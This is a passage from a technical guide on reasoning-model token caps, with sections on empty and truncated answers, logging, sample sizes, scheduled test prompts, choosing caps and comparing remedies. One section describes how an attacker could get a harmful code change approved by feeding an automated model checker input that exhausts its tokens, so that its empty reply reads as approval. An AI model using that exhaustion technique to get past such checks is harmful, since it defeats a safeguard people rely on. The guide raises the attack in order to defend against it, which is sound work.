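| None | Limit | Far below the cap | Provider fault, full context window or an unnoticed lower cap | Check the settings and the input length |
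| None | Normal | Two or three | The model ended its turn early | Rearrange the conversation |
| None | Normal | Many, but below the cap | Provider fault | Retry once and keep the log |
| Present, but fails to parse | Normal | Any | Wrong status or a formatting error | Treat as unfinished |

The program should check reasoning's share of the output tokens last, because that share is a poor test of failure on its own. A correct one-word answer to a hard question may follow 10,000 reasoning tokens, a share of more than 99.9%. The share becomes useful once the program has detected that the answer is missing.

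### Empty replies from automated checks

Many products use a model to check something, such as whether a payment looks fraudulent or a code change is safe. Suppose a program asks the model to list any problems with a code change and approves the change if the reply lists none. An empty reply contains no problems, so the program approves the change even though nobody has checked it.

The hardest cases are the most likely to pass unchecked, because they tend to need the most reasoning. An attacker could also get a harmful change approved by including text that makes the checker run out of tokens, since inputs that cause long reasoning are easy to produce.

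The program should therefore require an explicit verdict, such as a field that must contain "approve" or "reject", and treat anything else as a failed check. An attacker who can exhaust the checker can then block legitimate work or flood the people who review failures, but deployers are more likely to notice a backlog than a false approval.

### What to log

A single response can't show whether failures are becoming more common. For that, the deployer needs records for each combination of model version, effort setting and type of task, since an average over all calls can hide a failure that affects only one of them. Useful measures are:

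- **The rates of empty and truncated answers**, kept separate because users experience them differently.
- **The 95th and 99th percentiles of reasoning tokens**, meaning the lengths that 5% and 1% of calls exceed. The average may barely move when the longest calls get much longer.
- **The share of calls that use more than 90% of the cap.** Most of these may still succeed, but a small increase in reasoning would make them fail. Many calls with almost the same count, below the cap, suggest a limit in the provider's system.
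- **The time to the first visible text**, which is roughly how long the user waits while the model reasons.
- **The cost per delivered answer**, including failed calls and retries.

OpenAI suggests asking the model for a short preamble before it reasons, so that users see something sooner. This reduces the time to first text but not the wait for the answer, so the measure is easy to misread.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, advises checking the rate of truncated answers before trusting any accuracy score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that if few responses hit the token cap and the score is still low, the cause must be something else, such as the prompt or the software that extracts the answer.

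### How many calls it takes

Suppose a deployer makes 300 test calls and none comes back empty. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

The deployer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. For a product that makes 10,000 calls a day, that could still mean up to 100 empty answers a day. When a test finds no failures, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of calls, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 calls.

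Detecting a change takes a similar number of calls. Suppose the deployer knows from long experience that 1% of calls come back empty, and wants to notice if the rate rises to 3%. In a batch of 300 calls, the expected number of empty answers rises from three to nine. An alarm set to go off at seven or more empty answers would detect the rise about 80% of the time, and would go off by mistake in 3.3% of normal batches. A deployer who doesn't know the starting rate has to compare two samples, and needs about 770 calls in each for the same chance of detection.

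A deployer who checks 20 combinations of model, effort and task every week would get about 34 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to nine empty answers reduces that to about four. The higher threshold gives only a 55% chance of detecting the rise in any one week, but a 79% chance of detecting it within two weeks.

These figures assume that calls are independent, but they often aren't. If 300 calls include the same difficult request 20 times, those 20 may all fail together. The calls then provide less information than 300 different requests would, so the real uncertainty is larger.

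### Scheduled test prompts

When failures increase, either the users' requests or the model may have changed. Deployers can tell which by sending the same set of test prompts every day or week, since a rise in failures on those prompts can't come from a change in requests.

Providers do change models without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 services from 10 providers over more than four months. Each check requested a single token along with its probability, which shifts if the model or its settings change. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they could not share details, and one of those two added that it makes changes regularly.

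That method needs token probabilities, which not every provider supplies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output. It searches for inputs on which a tiny change to the model noticeably alters the output, then resends them and compares the results. The paper puts the method's cost at one thirtieth of that of the next cheapest method that works without probabilities. Neither method is designed to show whether the model now reasons for longer, so deployers worried about exhaustion should also record the token counts of their test prompts.

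Deployers can detect a change in reasoning length much sooner from token counts than from empty answers. If token counts vary between runs as much as Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured for GPT-5 Mini, about 57 calls before a change and 57 after give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in reasoning. Sending thirty prompts twice a day would be enough, since that makes 60 calls a day. The same increase might not produce a single empty answer in that time.

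Some changes are documented but easy to overlook. Most Claude models use "high" effort by default, but Anthropic's *Effort* gives "medium" as the default for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A deployer who upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting the effort level therefore moves down a level, which lowered Opus 5.5's score on *Argo-Bench* by about a tenth. Anthropic also recalibrated the levels for Sonnet 5.5, so "high" doesn't produce the same amount of reasoning as on Sonnet 5.

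Software between the deployer and the model can change or drop the setting too. Together AI converts "low" and "medium" to "high", and "high" to "max", for one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, the company's agent software accepts a thinking budget for Grok and Mistral models but never sends it to them.

To detect problems like these, a deployer can send each test prompt twice, once with the effort setting explicitly at its default and once without the setting. Anthropic states that the two have exactly the same effect, so a lasting gap between them would suggest that the default has changed. A small gap may be due to chance, as in Moon's experiment, where two equivalent requests differed in cost by 15%.

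The set should also include one request with a cap deliberately set too low. If the product doesn't record that response as a failure, the deployer's own software has a fault.

### Setting a cap from a pilot sample

OpenAI suggests reserving 25,000 tokens and expects deployers to adjust that number with experience. Other advice varies by model and task. Together AI suggests about 30,000 for gpt-oss at "high" effort. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for Opus 5 at its two highest settings, and using the maximum of 128,000 for programming agents built on Sonnet 5.5.

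Deployers can estimate how many tokens their own requests need by running a pilot sample. The pilot should use the same model, effort setting and kinds of request as the product, with the cap set as high as the model allows. A low cap would cut off the longest calls at the same length, hiding how many tokens each one needed.

Suppose a deployer runs 300 calls with a cap of 64,000 tokens. Two reach the cap, and the other 298 finish with a median of 1,800 tokens and a maximum of 14,200. A cap of 16,000 would have let the same 298 finish and cut the cost of the other two by three quarters. By the same calculation as for empty answers, the deployer can be about 95% confident that at most 1% of calls that finish on their own would need more than 14,200 tokens.

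OpenAI's cap of 25,000 tokens would also have let all 298 finish. It would have added 9,000 tokens to each of the two runaway calls and none to the others, an average of 60 tokens per call. A generous cap therefore adds few tokens overall when runaways are rare, but many if they are common or if an attacker can cause them.

A small pilot is risky because it can easily miss the longest calls. Fifty calls have a 61% chance of including none from the longest 1%. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) argues that output lengths are heavy-tailed, meaning that very long responses are much more common than they would be if long lengths became exponentially rarer. In its model, the chance that a response exceeds *n* tokens eventually falls in proportion to

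1 / *n*^α

where α is a constant that depends on the model and the task. If α is 2, reducing the share of responses cut off from 1% to 0.1% requires a cap about 3.2 times as high. Multiplying the longest pilot response by 1.1 and calling that a safety margin may therefore achieve little.

Response lengths differ greatly between models. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) collected 45,000 responses from three models under a cap of 65,536 tokens. The model with the shortest responses finished 99% of them within 2,039 tokens, while the other two, Nano and Super, took up to 18,096 and 22,804 tokens to finish the same share. OpenAI's 25,000 would have covered at least 99% of responses from each model, but it is about twelve times the first model's figure and only slightly above Super's.

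Of the 45,000 responses, 31 reached the cap, and 25 of those were repeating themselves exactly by the end. Halving the cap would have cut off seven correct answers, five from Super and two from Nano. It would also have saved at least a million tokens on the 31 capped responses, worth about $9 at Gemini 3.5 Flash's price. The higher cap was therefore the better choice for these models if a correct answer is worth at least about $1.30. The comparison doesn't measure how many more answers an even higher cap would have recovered, though the repetition suggests very few.

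After choosing a cap, the deployer should check it by raising it once more. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models*, 3.0% of responses hit a cap of 512 tokens and accuracy was 92.04%. At 1,024 tokens, 0.2% hit the cap and accuracy rose by 1.14 points. If another increase changes neither figure, the cap is no longer affecting the results.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it costs | Where it fails |
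|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cap | Reasoning that would have ended with more room | More tokens on long calls, and a longer wait | Loops, and a full context window |
| Lower effort | Too much reasoning for the task | Possibly accuracy | Hard tasks that need the reasoning |
| Identical retry | Temporary faults and unluckily long runs | A second charge | Requests that exhaust the budget almost every time |
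| Separate thinking budget | Reasoning that leaves no room for the answer | Accuracy, if the reasoning stops too early | Models that don't offer one or treat it as a target |
| Second answering pass | Useful reasoning without a conclusion | Another call, and the unfinished reasoning as input | Providers that hide the reasoning |
| Another model | Loops and faults specific to one model | Separate testing, and different mistakes | Tasks that are hard for both models |
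| A person | Cases that no automatic remedy resolves | Staff time and delay | Large volumes |

When Claude reaches its token cap, Anthropic recommends raising the cap if the task needed the reasoning and lowering the effort if the model was overthinking. A deployer usually can't tell which case applies to a single call, but it can collect 50 requests that ran out of budget, run each one with a higher cap and again with lower effort, and grade the answers. If the answers are equally good, lowering the effort is the cheaper fix.

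Lowering the effort setting in the middle of a conversation can make input more expensive. Providers charge less for input they have recently processed and stored, but changing the effort setting on Claude normally makes the stored conversation unusable. Several recent Claude models accept a different setting for a single message without this effect.

An identical retry works best when the request failed by chance. Suppose that 3% of requests always exhaust the budget and each of the others has a 2% chance of doing so. About 4.9% of first attempts fail, and an identical retry succeeds for 38% of them. Nearly all the requests that fail twice are ones that always fail, so a third attempt succeeds for only about 1%. The deployer should therefore change something after at most one identical retry. If an open-weight model runs at temperature zero, even the first identical retry will probably fail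 in the same way.

When Claude ends its turn with an empty reply, Anthropic advises against sending the same conversation back. If rearranging the messages doesn't help, the program can add a new message asking Claude to continue. For truncated answers, Anthropic gives sample code that sends back the partial text with a similar message to get the rest. This can't help if the model ran out of tokens while reasoning, because there is no partial text to send back.

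A strict thinking budget, such as vLLM's, prevents most empty answers but can hide the problem. When the budget runs out, the model answers from unfinished reasoning and stops normally, so the response passes all the checks on its form. Operators should record how many calls reach the thinking budget and grade those answers separately. For commercial models that don't offer a budget, Docker's agent software raises the output cap on small internal tasks, such as writing a title, so that hidden reasoning doesn't use up the tokens needed for the text.

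If the operator can read the unfinished reasoning, a second answering pass may recover part of its value, as it did in Nie and colleagues' tests.

A deployer who retries at higher effort after an empty answer should also raise the token cap and limit total spending across attempts. Three failed attempts of 64,000 tokens each cost about $1.73 in total at $9 per million tokens.

Retrying an agent's task needs more caution because it could repeat an action such as a refund. The program should check the log of tool calls before any retry, and pass the case to a person if the log doesn't show which steps are complete. Human review is practical only for a small number of remaining cases. If 1% of 10,000 daily calls failed, reviewing them at three minutes each would take five hours of staff time a day.

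### What stays undetectable

These checks detect missing, incomplete and malformed answers, but they can't detect when a model finds the right answer, rejects it during further reasoning and gives a wrong one. That response has answer text, a normal stop code, valid formatting and an ordinary token count. The deployer can grade a sample of answers at two effort settings to check whether the higher setting does worse. This gives an error rate for each setting, but it doesn't identify which ungraded answers are wrong or show that the model ever found the right one.

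Deployers also can't see why a run was long. Rerunning the request shows whether it usually leads to long runs, but not whether it needs that much reasoning or reliably sends the model into a loop.
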